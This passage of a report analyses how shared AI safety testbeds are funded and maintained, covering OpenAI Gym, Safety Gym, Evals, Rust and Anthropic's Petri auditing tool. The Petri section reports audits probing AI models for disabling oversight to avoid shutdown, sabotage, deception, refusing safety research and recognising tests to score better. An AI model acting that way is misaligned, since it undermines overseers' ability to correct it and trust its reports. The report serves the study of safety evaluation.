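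The paper's result about openness concerns capabilities research. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Publishing safety tools doesn't have this effect, because a developer can share its tests and still keep its lead. Gan makes a similar point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord's safety audits may lower the risk, but each company has as much to gain from speed as before.

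### When faster safety progress helps developers hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two developers continually adjust how fast they advance, from a complete pause to full speed, and each can see how capable the other's models are. Safety progress raises a capability threshold at a steady rate. There is no danger while both developers stay below the threshold, but if either exceeds it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each developer's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

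The developers can race at full speed forever or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as the threshold rises. Suppose full speed is 1, safety progresses at speed g, and a developer's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2 while its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1. If both race instead of pacing themselves, their profits grow faster by 1 − g. They will not pace themselves indefinitely if the danger above the threshold is too small to outweigh this gain. A developer that paces itself while its rival races loses 2(1 − g) in profit growth. If the danger outweighs this loss, a developer does better by slowing down even if its rival never does, so permanent racing isn't an equilibrium.

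The next table takes the rate of disaster above the threshold to be 0.45 and constant. The numbers are again invented.

| Speed of safety progress | Danger needed before pacing can last | Danger above which permanent racing can't last | What can happen at a danger of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | racing |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | racing or pacing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | pacing |

Faster safety progress reduces what a developer gives up by showing restraint, because it can still advance quickly while staying below the threshold. In the middle row, both developers would be better off if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to. A better testbed could therefore make restraint possible, but the developers might still race.

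The two papers disagree mainly because they describe safety progress differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety progress raises a safe speed limit, so developers that obey the limit gain more. In Gan's model, no speed is completely safe, and better safety knowledge reduces the danger that a delay would have removed. Fudenberg and Koh's model has some of this effect too, since faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous. But they show that, under their assumptions about risk, the larger gain from obeying the limit outweighs it. Their developers can also react to each other, so one can slow down and wait to see whether the other follows, whereas Gan's developers choose a fixed share once.

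If a testbed's tests could reliably show that a model was safe to develop further, they would work like the threshold, and developers that trusted the same tests could agree on when to stop. Tests that only catch some faults are closer to Gan's case, because they make racing a little less dangerous. Most current tests seem to be of this second kind, since passing one doesn't prove that a model is safe.

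In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety progresses by itself, so neither developer can speed it up by paying for a testbed. If a developer could, and doing so led both to switch from racing to pacing, the testbed would be worth much more than its direct effect on safety.

Fudenberg and Koh's model also gives developers a reason to want outsiders to test AI models before release. It includes a delay between when a developer builds a more capable model and when its rival can observe it. A longer delay lets a developer build a larger lead in secret, and at moderate levels of danger, pacing breaks down once the delay is too long. A shared testbed could shorten the delay if trusted outsiders ran it on unreleased models and reported the results. A testbed that each developer ran in private would not shorten it, even if they all used the same software.

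## OpenAI's Gym and Safety Gym: free release and later upkeep

The models mostly treat a testbed as a one-time expense for its developer. But software stops working unless someone keeps adapting it to new computers and new versions of the programs it relies on, so a free testbed needs money or labour for as long as people use it. OpenAI has been releasing free testbeds since 2016, and their later history shows who maintains a testbed once its builder loses interest.

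### A common interface for learning agents

The first and most widely used of them, Gym, is a toolkit for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Anyone could use Gym for free, including OpenAI's rivals. It isn't a safety testbed itself, but OpenAI later built one on top of it.

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes a collection of practice tasks, called environments, which included Atari games, the board game Go and simulated robots. All of them used the same few commands. One started a new attempt at the task, and another passed on the agent's action and returned what the agent would see next, the reward it had earned and whether the attempt was over. A researcher could therefore try one learning algorithm on many tasks without rewriting it. OpenAI also promised to give an environment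 a new version number whenever it changed, so that nobody would compare scores from different versions.

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) called Gym's interface the de facto standard in the field. By October 2022, Gym had been installed more than 43 million times, according to the Farama Foundation (2022), the nonprofit that now maintains its successor. Many of those installations were probably automatic, so a better measure of Gym's use is the number of projects that used it on the code-hosting site GitHub, which was more than 32,000.

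### How outsiders took over Gym

According to the Farama Foundation, OpenAI put few resources into Gym after its release, and by late 2020 nobody was maintaining it. OpenAI had also hoped to add tasks in which several agents cooperate or compete. *Unified Distributed Environment* (2022) noted that this was still pending six years later. By then, 13 outside contributors had built a separate library, PettingZoo, for such tasks. In early 2021, OpenAI gave the PettingZoo developers control of Gym's code.

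The new maintainers, all volunteers, found that Gym often wouldn't install. They fixed that, wrote its first full documentation site and removed its dependence on several abandoned programs. In October 2022 they announced the Farama Foundation and released Gymnasium, a copy of Gym that they would develop from then on. Projects that already used the latest version of Gym could switch by changing one line of code. According to a notice on Gym's documentation site, Gym will receive no more updates or bug fixes.

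The foundation was asking for donations when it published this history, so it had a reason to stress the neglect. But OpenAI handed over the code, which it would be unlikely to do if its own staff were still maintaining it.

Some of the new maintainers' work improved the tests as well as keeping them running. Gym didn't clearly distinguish attempts that ended because the agent had finished or failed the task from those that ended because time had run out. Gymnasium reports the two separately. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gymnasium* that the distinction matters because many algorithms learn by estimating how much reward is still to come. That amount is zero after a real ending, but after a time limit the agent could have gone on earning reward, so an algorithm that confuses the two learns from wrong estimates.

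Gymnasium was still in active development in September 2025, when Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, recorded a change made to Gymnasium's code the day before. Much of the work is routine. One release listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gymnasium* added support for Python 3.13, a newer version of the programming language. To do so, the maintainers had to move out into a separate package some old robot environments that relied on mujoco-py, a program that OpenAI had built but nobody maintained any more.

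### How Safety Gym scored reward and safety

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 to measure whether agents could learn a task without doing too much damage along the way. In its announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), the company said it hoped such open, shared systems would make it easier for AI developers to work together on safety.

In each environment, a simulated robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box. Three robots, three tasks and three levels of difficulty make 27 environments. The easiest nine contain nothing dangerous and are for debugging. The other 18 test safety by cluttering the space with hazards such as danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes at random with every attempt, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

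Safety Gym rewards the robot for progress on the task and counts its unsafe actions separately. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designers shouldn't merge the two into one score. If a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision, its designer has to guess the right fine before training starts. The car drives recklessly if the fine is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. With separate scores, the designer sets an acceptable number of collisions and lets the algorithm adjust the fine.

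In the experiments, each attempt lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per attempt. Ray and colleagues scored each agent on its average reward, its average number of unsafe steps, and the share of unsafe steps over all of training. They included the last measure because an agent that trains in the real world can hurt people before it has learned to avoid unsafe steps. An agent that exceeds the limit ranks below every agent that stays within it, however much reward it earns.

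The table gives averages over the 18 environments, with three training runs in each. Ray and colleagues set the results of PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores safety, to 1.

| Training method | Reward | Unsafe steps above the limit | Unsafe steps over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring safety | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, ignoring safety | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with an adjustable penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
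| TRPO with an adjustable penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO, designed to obey limits | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The adjustable penalty removed nearly all of the excess but reduced the reward by two-thirds or more. CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) did much worse on safety than the simpler penalty methods. This contradicted an earlier paper led by Joshua Achiam, who helped develop CPO and also worked on Safety Gym. With the four-legged robot, the penalty methods earned at most about 5% of PPO's reward. Safety Gym could therefore still measure plenty of further progress when OpenAI stopped working on it.

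### What became of Safety Gym

OpenAI had archived Safety Gym's code by February 2024 and tells users to expect no updates. That month, Ecosyste.ms recorded 135 copies made by other users and 16 unresolved issues. Practical problems had started earlier because Safety Gym depended heavily on mujoco-py, which received no updates or support after 2021. In Varian's terms, this is a weakest-link problem, since a testbed is only as usable as the least well-maintained program it needs.

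People still wanted Safety Gym, though. The 2022 survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* described it as one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. A team based mainly at Peking University (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) released a successor, *Safety-Gymnasium*, which runs on Gymnasium and doesn't need mujoco-py. The team reduced the shaking of two of the original robots, made the graphics twice as fast, and added new robots, tasks for several agents and more realistic vision. They also published 16 safe-learning algorithms for others to compare.

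Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium, has also had upkeep problems. An early 2025 copy of RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / safety-gymnasium* page shows 70 code changes in two years, the last nine months earlier. According to the project's documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, users have to download the newest versions by hand because they are too large for the usual installation service, and Python 3.11 doesn't work.

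Other researchers also built alternatives. In 2021, one released Bullet Safety Gym, a variant that uses a different physics simulator, but he later archived it and now sends users to Safety-Gymnasium. *GUARD* (2023) is another benchmark based partly on Safety Gym's code. So within four years one testbed had at least three follow-ups, and the best known of them seemed poorly maintained. Academic careers may explain this, since a new benchmark can lead to a publication and two more years of bug fixes usually can't. A field can therefore put too much effort into new versions and too little into maintaining them.

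### OpenAI Evals

OpenAI released a third free testbed, Evals, in 2023. It consists of a framework for testing language models and a public collection of tests that anyone could add to. OpenAI got something back from this one, because its terms allow the company to use the contributed data to improve its services.

In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded about 16,000 users bookmarking the project and 145 unresolved issues, but no change to the code since December 2024. OpenAI had not marked the project as archived. An inactive project without that label is arguably worse for users than Safety Gym, because they can't tell whether anyone will answer them.

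OpenAI also runs a related but separate Evals platform on its own servers, where customers can test models through a website. In June 2026 it announced that it was closing this platform. Existing tests become read-only on October 31, 2026, according to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products being withdrawn. OpenAI plans to shut the platform down on November 30 and recommends that customers move to Promptfoo, another testing tool. People will still be able to run the published code on their own computers after the closure.

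### Neglect, a natural end or a handover

A lapse in upkeep could mean that the builder under-invested, that a research project had reached a reasonable end, or that someone else was better placed to continue the work. The five signs from the start of this report help distinguish these explanations.

The evidence suggests under-investment in Gym up to 2021, relative to the efficient level. OpenAI had been the main funder, 32,000 projects depended on the code, and upkeep had stopped. If better upkeep had saved each project just one hour a year, the total would equal the working time of 16 full-time engineers. Even if nine in ten of the projects were inactive, the time saved would equal the work of more than one full-time engineer, and Gym apparently had none in late 2020. The one-hour figure is a guess, but a broken installation can easily waste more than that.

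It may still have been in OpenAI's own interest to stop paying for upkeep, since most of the benefit went to others. It also isn't clear that OpenAI spent less than the industry-profit level, because that level doesn't count gains to students and academics, who were presumably many of the people who benefited. But giving outsiders control required almost nothing from OpenAI. If willing maintainers were available before 2021, the delay in handing over control was a clearer mistake than the decision to stop paying.

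A successful handover followed in 2021, although OpenAI doesn't seem to have planned it. Gymnasium's interface is still close to the original, and the Farama Foundation now has 12 core members and counts more than 400 million installations across all its libraries. Its finances look less secure. It had no paid developers in 2022, and it still asks for donations to pay its team.

Safety Gym is harder to judge. It looks like a research project that ended, since the accompanying paper answered its main questions and OpenAI eventually labelled the code honestly. But outsiders still wanted the testbed, and a university team had to rebuild part of it. The efficient level of upkeep was therefore above zero, though perhaps not by much, since safe reinforcement learning is a small field. OpenAI's licence made the rebuilding easier by letting others reuse the code without asking.

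The evidence for under-investment is weakest for the hosted Evals platform, because its users have plenty of other tools. VIPS's *Capability · Framework — evals*, a teaching guide, lists four alternatives to the open version alone. When several tools do much the same job, the savings from closing one may outweigh the burden on users who have to switch. The open version has 145 unresolved issues waiting for its maintainers, but nobody has shown how many of them matter.

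Rival developers also duplicated some of each other's work on Gym. DeepMind had made its own changes to the Atari simulator that Gym's games relied on, and the simulator's original authors worried that researchers using different versions would get results that others couldn't reproduce. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0* describes how those authors, DeepMind and OpenAI agreed to merge the work into a single public version. The Gymnasium team completed the merge years after OpenAI stopped maintaining Gym.

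### When Mozilla cut back on Rust

Gym is only one case, and nobody measured how its users behaved when OpenAI stopped maintaining it. Mozilla's withdrawal from the programming language Rust is better documented. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, developed Rust and was its chief sponsor. On August 11, 2020, it laid off many of the people working on the language.

Németh and Wachs (2025), in *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, studied what other programmers did after the layoffs. They collected almost two million commits (individual changes to code) that about 25,000 developers made to 24,000 Rust packages between January 2019 and February 2021. They fitted a growth trend to the weekly commit totals from before the layoffs, allowing for the time of year, and tested whether the totals dropped or grew more slowly afterwards.

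Commits immediately fell by 9%, and their growth slowed from about 0.9% a week to 0.3%. Most of the drop came from people Mozilla had never employed. Developers with Mozilla email addresses had made only 1.1% of commits in the first half of 2020, so losing all of them would have cut the total by only about 1%.

The next table shows how far commits fell below the earlier trend. The percentages are converted from Németh and Wachs's estimates, which they report as logarithms. "Distance" counts steps in a network that links two developers if both have contributed regularly to the same project.

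| Developers | Immediately | After 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9% | 19% |
| Mozilla developers | 44% | no significant difference |
| Distance 1 from Mozilla developers | 17% | 22% |
| Distance 2 | 16% | 35% |
| Distance 3 or more | 27% | 50% |

Mozilla's former staff soon returned to their earlier level of activity, while the people with the weakest links to them seemed to lose interest. The layoffs also discouraged newcomers. After 20 weeks, the numbers of new developers and new projects were both more than 20% below trend, although existing developers were no more likely to leave than before. Németh and Wachs conclude that Mozilla's backing had signaled that Rust was good and would last.

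The differences between the groups may be exaggerated. The network includes only people who were active before the layoffs, so a group could lose members afterwards but never gain any. A group with many recent arrivals would grow before August 2020 and shrink after it even if Mozilla had laid off no one, and commits from the most distant group had been growing fastest. The estimate for all developers avoids this problem, but it doesn't compare Rust with another programming language, and it assumes that Rust would have kept growing by about 60% a year, which no language can do for long. The sudden 9% drop is therefore more convincing than the later slowdown.

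Németh and Wachs also built a computer simulation that reproduces the fall in newcomers. They assumed that a sponsor makes people more interested in joining, so the simulation adds little evidence that sponsorship had this effect.

### Did others fill the gap?

Volunteers took over Gym within months after OpenAI stopped working on it, and by their own account they got more done in under two years than had been done in the previous five. This could mean that OpenAI had been crowding out other contributors, since some of them should return when a sponsor withdraws. But while OpenAI controlled the code, outsiders couldn't release a new version of Gym however much work they offered, so they may have held back because they lacked permission rather than because OpenAI's effort made theirs unnecessary.

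In Rust, others contributed less when the sponsor cut back, whereas crowding out would lead them to contribute more. The two results are compatible because the study counts commits to packages built with Rust, not work on the language itself. Packages are worth more when the language has a secure future, so they complement the sponsor's work instead of replacing it. Maintenance of the language is closer to Varian's shared good, and others did step in to support it. By February 2021, Amazon, Google, Huawei and Microsoft had joined Mozilla in announcing a Rust Foundation to manage the language's trademarks and domains.

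In a shared safety testbed, the core software is like the language, and the test scenarios that outsiders write for it are like the packages. If the builder leaves, someone who depends on the core may take it over, as happened with Gym. Meanwhile, outsiders may stop writing scenarios because they don't want to put work into a tool that might disappear. This risk is probably greater for a young testbed than it was for Gym, which was already the standard and had few serious competitors.

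Even when someone takes over, total effort can stay below the efficient level, as in the example with developers A and B. Volunteers took over Gym's upkeep with no paid staff. Safety Gym's users waited until 2023 for a successor, and its upkeep then slowed. A builder can shorten the gap in upkeep by naming a new maintainer before it stops work, as Anthropic did when it passed Petri to a nonprofit.

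## Anthropic's Petri: a developer's audit tool passes to a nonprofit

Anthropic handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026, seven months after releasing it and while still using it to test every new Claude model. Gym, by contrast, had no active maintainer by the time OpenAI gave outsiders control. Petri is the real case most like the testbed in the theoretical models, because a leading developer paid for it, anyone can use it for free, and at least one direct rival does.

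### How an audit works

Petri tests how a model behaves rather than what it can do. Researchers use it to look for tendencies such as deceiving users, flattering them or helping with harmful requests. One model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays everyone in it except the target, which is the model under test. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript.

A researcher first writes a seed, a short set of instructions for the auditor. In one seed from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the auditor plays a hospital administrator who asks the target, the AI system being tested, to review a difficult case. The patient files include a memo revealing that the administrators will shut down any system that favors expensive treatments. The target has access to a setting that turns off the administrators' monitoring, and the researcher wants to know whether the target will use it.

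Everything in the hospital is made up. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that the auditor also invents the results of any tools the target uses, so no real code runs. If the target refuses, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try something else. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dozens of dimensions, such as deception and self-preservation, and cites the messages that justify each score.

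Petri's main benefit is speed. Anthropic's researchers once spent more than an afternoon building an experiment by hand, and later recreated it with Petri in about 15 minutes. They also used shared infrastructure to build Petri, which is based on Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### What the published comparisons found

The first release came with 111 seeds and a comparison of 14 models. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 transcripts for each target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied as the safest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates.

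Anthropic warned against reading much into the absolute scores, because many seeds don't try to provoke the behavior being scored. It considers the relative scores more informative, but two of the models often failed to use their tools correctly, and others could tell that the situation was fake, for example because messages carried dates from before the model's training ended. The auditors also used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do when chatting with an AI. Anthropic thought that Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-preservation scores probably looked slightly too good because the model could tell it was in a fake situation.

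Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, was largely an attempt to fix this. It included a realism classifier, another model that checks what the auditor is about to send and returns it for rewriting if it seems implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the old seeds and added 70 new ones, for a total of 181. On Claude models, the rewritten seeds alone reduced the rate at which targets recognized a test by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. But some of the temptations had become so subtle that targets missed them, so a model could get a better score without being any safer.

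In the new comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then lying about them.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) offers some independent support for using relative scores. It ran Petri 2.0 on locally hosted models and on copies of them with their safety training removed. The judge's score for "concerning" behavior separated the two groups almost perfectly. But this was an easy test, because the leading developers' models differ from each other much less than these two groups did.

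Petri 3.0 came out with the transfer in May 2026. Users can now change the auditor and the target separately, and an add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software that customers use. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, Dish works with the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Petri 3.0 also connects to Bloom, another free tool from Anthropic, which generates many tests of one chosen behavior to measure it reliably, whereas Petri searches widely for anything worrying.

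### Who uses it

AISI is the best-documented outside user of Petri. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three Claude models and GPT-5 would sabotage safety research when working as research assistants. It found no sabotage, although two of the Claude models often refused to do the work. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues) later tested four newer Claude models, also with tools built on Petri. Kai Fronsdal, the lead author of Petri, is also an author of this second study, so AISI is not entirely separate from Petri's developer.

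Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a rival using Petri. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* introduces Gram, an auditing framework that builds on Petri. In *Gram* (2026), Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs across 17 scenarios that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. DeepMind published this work on May 28, 2026, 20 days after Mitchell (2026) reported the transfer in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, so it almost certainly started using Petri while Anthropic still controlled it.

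The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. Before Petri's release, Anthropic used similar auditing agents to test OpenAI's models in a joint exercise, but that doesn't show that OpenAI adopted Petri.

Anthropic's launch post also named MATS, a training program for safety researchers, and its own fellowship program among the early adopters. But Petri came out of those two programs, so their members hardly count as outsiders. Independent research papers are better evidence of outside use. For example, *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) ran 1,500 audits for each of the training methods it compared, and *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) calls Petri a leading tool in automated evaluation.

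### Who pays, and what the other signs suggest

Anthropic paid for at least part of the early work through its fellowship program, but hasn't published the cost. The current funding is less clear. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the tool as a collaboration with AISI's Red Team, so a government body presumably contributes staff time. Neither that page nor Anthropic's announcement of the transfer names Meridian Labs' funders, who could include a philanthropist, a government or Anthropic itself.

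Such funding can be precarious, as related work on Inspect suggests. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, is a founder at Meridian Labs, according to AISI. A programmer whose Inspect code Meridian Labs had reused was asking on the donation site Manifund for another $10,000 to cover the next month, until they could find long-term funding (Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*).

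Petri is free, but users pay for the computing. A full audit takes a few hours and what Meridian Labs calls a "non-trivial" amount of spending on model access. Some of that money goes to Anthropic, whose models are the auditor and judge in Meridian's examples, but the sums are probably too small to matter to a company of its size.

Petri appears well maintained so far. It has had two major updates since its release, and the maintainers have kept up with changes in the models. For example, auditors could once write the opening words of a target's reply, but many new models don't allow this, so the feature is now off by default. Five months is too short to tell whether Meridian Labs can sustain this upkeep.

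Outsiders have contributed ideas as well as code. Petri 2.0 took from Souly and colleagues the distinction between clues from the task itself, such as access to unusual secrets, and clues from a badly simulated environment. But there is little sign that outsiders have added to the shared library of scenarios, or seeds, although Anthropic asked them to. Petri had 181 seeds in January 2026, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a paper from September, counts 173, though some new seeds may have replaced old ones. It would not be surprising if users took the free seeds and kept their own private, particularly since a secret scenario stays useful for longer.

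Several teams have also done overlapping work on realism. Souly and colleagues found that the public version of Petri often produced unrealistic tests, so they built their own version to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They worked out how Claude Code operated by intercepting its requests to Anthropic. When they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the results, it rated their version less test-like than the original 74% of the time. Anthropic separately gave its auditor real instructions and codebases to copy from, and *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes a third approach, which gives the auditor a prepared environment.

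Anthropic could presumably have supplied the details of Claude Code with far less work than a government institute would need to reconstruct them. This resembles Tsoy's model, where customers each pay for something the provider could have supplied to all of them. It suggests Anthropic at first invested less than was efficient in this part of Petri, though it may have had commercial reasons to keep the details private. Dish now gives everyone something similar.

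Users can download Petri without waiting, but model providers can still limit its use. Meridian Labs warns that providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests. A developer can therefore make its own models hard to audit, even when good audit tools are free.

### Why build it and give it away?

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic built Petri because it needed the tool itself. The company had used auditing agents to assess Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it released Petri, and has used Petri on every Claude model since. In the example with developers A and B, this kind of urgent need led A to spend $6 million immediately instead of waiting for B.

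Once A has built a tool for itself, sharing it is a separate decision and costs much less than building it. Suppose A has spent its $6 million, and outsiders would add $1 million worth of fixes and scenarios to a public version. Those additions are worth 6 ln(7/6), or about $0.92 million, to A. A therefore gains from sharing if writing the documentation, answering questions and helping B cost it less than that.

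Petri fits this account fairly well, because the public version seems to be a by-product of internal work. A summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, titled *Petri*, describes Petri 2.0 as a smaller version of the company's internal audit. When Anthropic first released Petri, its internal tools already included a realism classifier similar to the one it released publicly three and a half months later. The delay might have been a deliberate head start, but it could just as easily be the time it took to make internal code fit for release.

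Reputation may have made sharing more attractive. Giving away a tool that was expensive to build can help convince regulators, customers and job applicants that a developer takes safety seriously. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025) began by saying that the company was "doubling down on artificial intelligence safety", the kind of coverage a company would hope for. However, journalists write about launches and rarely about bug fixes, so a developer that cares mostly about its reputation would spend generously on new releases and too little on upkeep. Handing over Petri after a well-publicized launch would be consistent with that motive, but equally consistent with wanting the tool to be well looked after.

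### When the builder's test becomes the standard

These three motives seem unlikely to push spending above the efficient level, but a fourth might. A developer may gain at its rivals' expense if regulators and customers come to judge all models by its test. Its own models will tend to do well, because its engineers have spent years fixing the faults that the test reveals. It also decides which behaviors count as faults. The possible gain is growing because companies are promising to let outsiders check their work, and those outsiders will need tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the White House accord includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

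Suppose A's testbed becomes the standard, and this is worth an additional s ln G million dollars to A, all from customers who would otherwise have chosen B. B loses what A gains, so this adds nothing to the developers' combined profit, but it gives A more incentive to spend. The table uses the original example, including the public gain of 5 ln G.

| Value to A of setting the standard | A spends ($ million) | Industry-profit level | Efficient level |
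|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 ln G | 9 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 ln G | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 ln G | 16 | 10 | 15 |

A modest prize for setting the standard helps here because it offsets some of the free-riding. A spends more than the efficient level only if the prize exceeds everyone else's gain from the testbed, which in this example means s is above 9.

But A may also spend the money on the wrong things. If it spends $12 million, and a third of that goes on scenarios that only make its own models look good, the developers get a testbed as useful as one that cost $8 million. They have then spent too much by the industry-profit benchmark and still have too little testing.

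Rivals can make this worse by promoting their own tests. If setting the standard is worth $20 million to the winner, and each of two developers has a chance of winning equal to its share of the total spending, each will spend $5 million. Together they will spend $10 million to determine which of them gets a prize that one of them would have won anyway.

Some of the evidence is consistent with Petri favoring Anthropic's models. Claude models came first or joint first in both published comparisons, and Anthropic had tuned the judge's instructions for Claude Opus 4.1. Both facts have innocent explanations. A developer that has worked hard on the behaviors Petri measures should do well on a fair test of them, and developers naturally tune a tool with the model they have at hand.

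The evidence against this is stronger. An OpenAI model roughly tied with Claude both times, and SiliconANGLE noted that the first audit found problems in every model, including Anthropic's own. Anthropic used judges from rival companies and published what it learned about their biases. The clearest was that GPT-5 scored OpenAI's models more leniently than other judges did, which would have helped a competitor. Anthropic also told users that Petri was not primarily a benchmark, and that they should treat its seeds and scoring dimensions as examples to change. This advice suggests that the company was not trying to impose its own test.

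Users have taken this advice. *Shallow Beliefs* kept only 101 of the 173 seeds and 8 of the 38 scoring dimensions. AISI and DeepMind wrote their own scenarios, and *Alignment Forecasting* used GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge, so no Anthropic model took part. Users seem to be adopting the software and the three-model design rather than Anthropic's view of good behavior. Software that anyone can read and change is much harder for a developer to tilt in its own favor. The risk would return if regulators or customers began to compare models by their scores on the default seeds.

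### How much the transfer changes

Anthropic said it transferred Petri so that the results would be "seen as neutral and credible" across the industry. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded an institute in January 2026 to promote outside audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) summarizes his view that AI companies shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework.

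The transfer deals with only part of that complaint. Meridian Labs now decides what goes into the standard version of Petri, so Anthropic can no longer quietly change it to favor Claude. But most of the seeds and scoring dimensions probably still date from when Anthropic ran the project. Anthropic also still runs Petri on its own unreleased models and decides what to publish about them. To remove that conflict of interest, outsiders would have to run the tests before release, as Souly and colleagues did with an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. But evaluators told NPR that they have much less power than the companies they assess.

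Changing Petri's maintainer does not address two problems that can make even a neutral test a poor one. *Audit tools of the trade* finds that results can depend on what background material the auditor receives. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about situations outside the test.

The transfer could still make rivals more willing to contribute, because they would no longer be improving a competitor's property. DeepMind, a rival, used and extended Petri without this reassurance. It is less clear whether rivals will now give scenarios, staff or money to the shared version. So far, AISI is the only outside body that Meridian Labs names as a partner.

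Giving up control also weakens one of a developer's motives for funding the tool. In the example, a developer that can no longer gain from setting the standard has no reason to spend more than the $6 million its own needs justify. It may spend less if it expects the new maintainer to do the work. Moving Petri to a neutral maintainer protects it from over-investment that suits Anthropic, but makes under-investment in upkeep more likely unless Meridian Labs has another source of money. If that money came mainly from Anthropic, the upkeep would be more secure, but Meridian Labs would depend on a company whose models Petri is supposed to test.

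## Other ways to pay: an oil-spill containment company, the Frontier Model Forum and a government framework

OpenAI and Anthropic paid for their testbeds and let everyone use them for free. A developer can avoid paying alone by charging users, pooling money with rivals or leaving the job to a government. Oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico charge users for shared emergency equipment. Six large AI developers pool a little money, and the British government pays for a testing framework that anyone can download.

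### A billion dollars after Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, a BP well called Macondo blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Anderson, Cohen and colleagues (2011) recount in *Managing Risk through Liability, Regulation, and Innovation* that the accident killed 11 workers and led to a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf. The moratorium stopped BP's competitors from drilling too. Engineers needed nearly three months to stop the oil because nobody had equipment ready to close a leaking well 5,000 feet down.

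On July 21, six days after engineers first capped the well, ExxonMobil, Shell, Chevron and ConocoPhillips announced they would build a system to contain the next blowout. Each would put in $250 million, according to Bud's Offshore Energy's *Marine Well Containment Company* (2010). The group would also cover any additional costs, according to Claims Journal's *Big Oil Companies Plan $1 Billion Gulf Containment Project* (2010). A new nonprofit, the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC), would own the equipment and keep it ready.

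The central piece is a capping stack, an assembly that crews attach to a leaking well to shut off the oil or divert it to ships. In *Testimony on “Gulf of Mexico”*, Massey (2011), the company's chief executive, told Congress that an interim system, ready since February 2011, could work at depths of 8,000 feet and process 60,000 barrels of fluid a day. An expanded version, due in 2012, would work at 10,000 feet and process 100,000 barrels a day. By the time of the testimony, BP, Apache, Anadarko, BHP Billiton, Statoil and Hess had joined the four founders. The ten members accounted for about 70% of the deepwater wells drilled in the Gulf from 2007 to 2009.

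The founders were paying to resume drilling as well as to protect against spills. *The Marine Well Containment System* (LSU Center for Energy Studies, 2010), their slides from October of that year, describes their plans as matching what the administration and Congress expected before drilling resumed. One company's accident had hurt the whole industry, and the risk of the same happening in AI seemed the strongest selfish reason for a developer to share its tests. If another moratorium would cost a founder $2 billion (an invented figure), a $250 million contribution pays for itself once it lowers the chance of a moratorium by 12.5 percentage points.

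### Why the fees needed a permit rule

The members split the costs of development and operation. By July 2011 each had an equal share and an equal vote, according to *Marine Well Containment Company* (Massey, 2011). If the six newcomers paid a full share of the first $1 billion, each founder's contribution fell from $250 million to $100 million. Other drillers can use the system for a per-well fee, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BHP Billiton latest to join MWCC*. The company doesn't appear to have published the fee.

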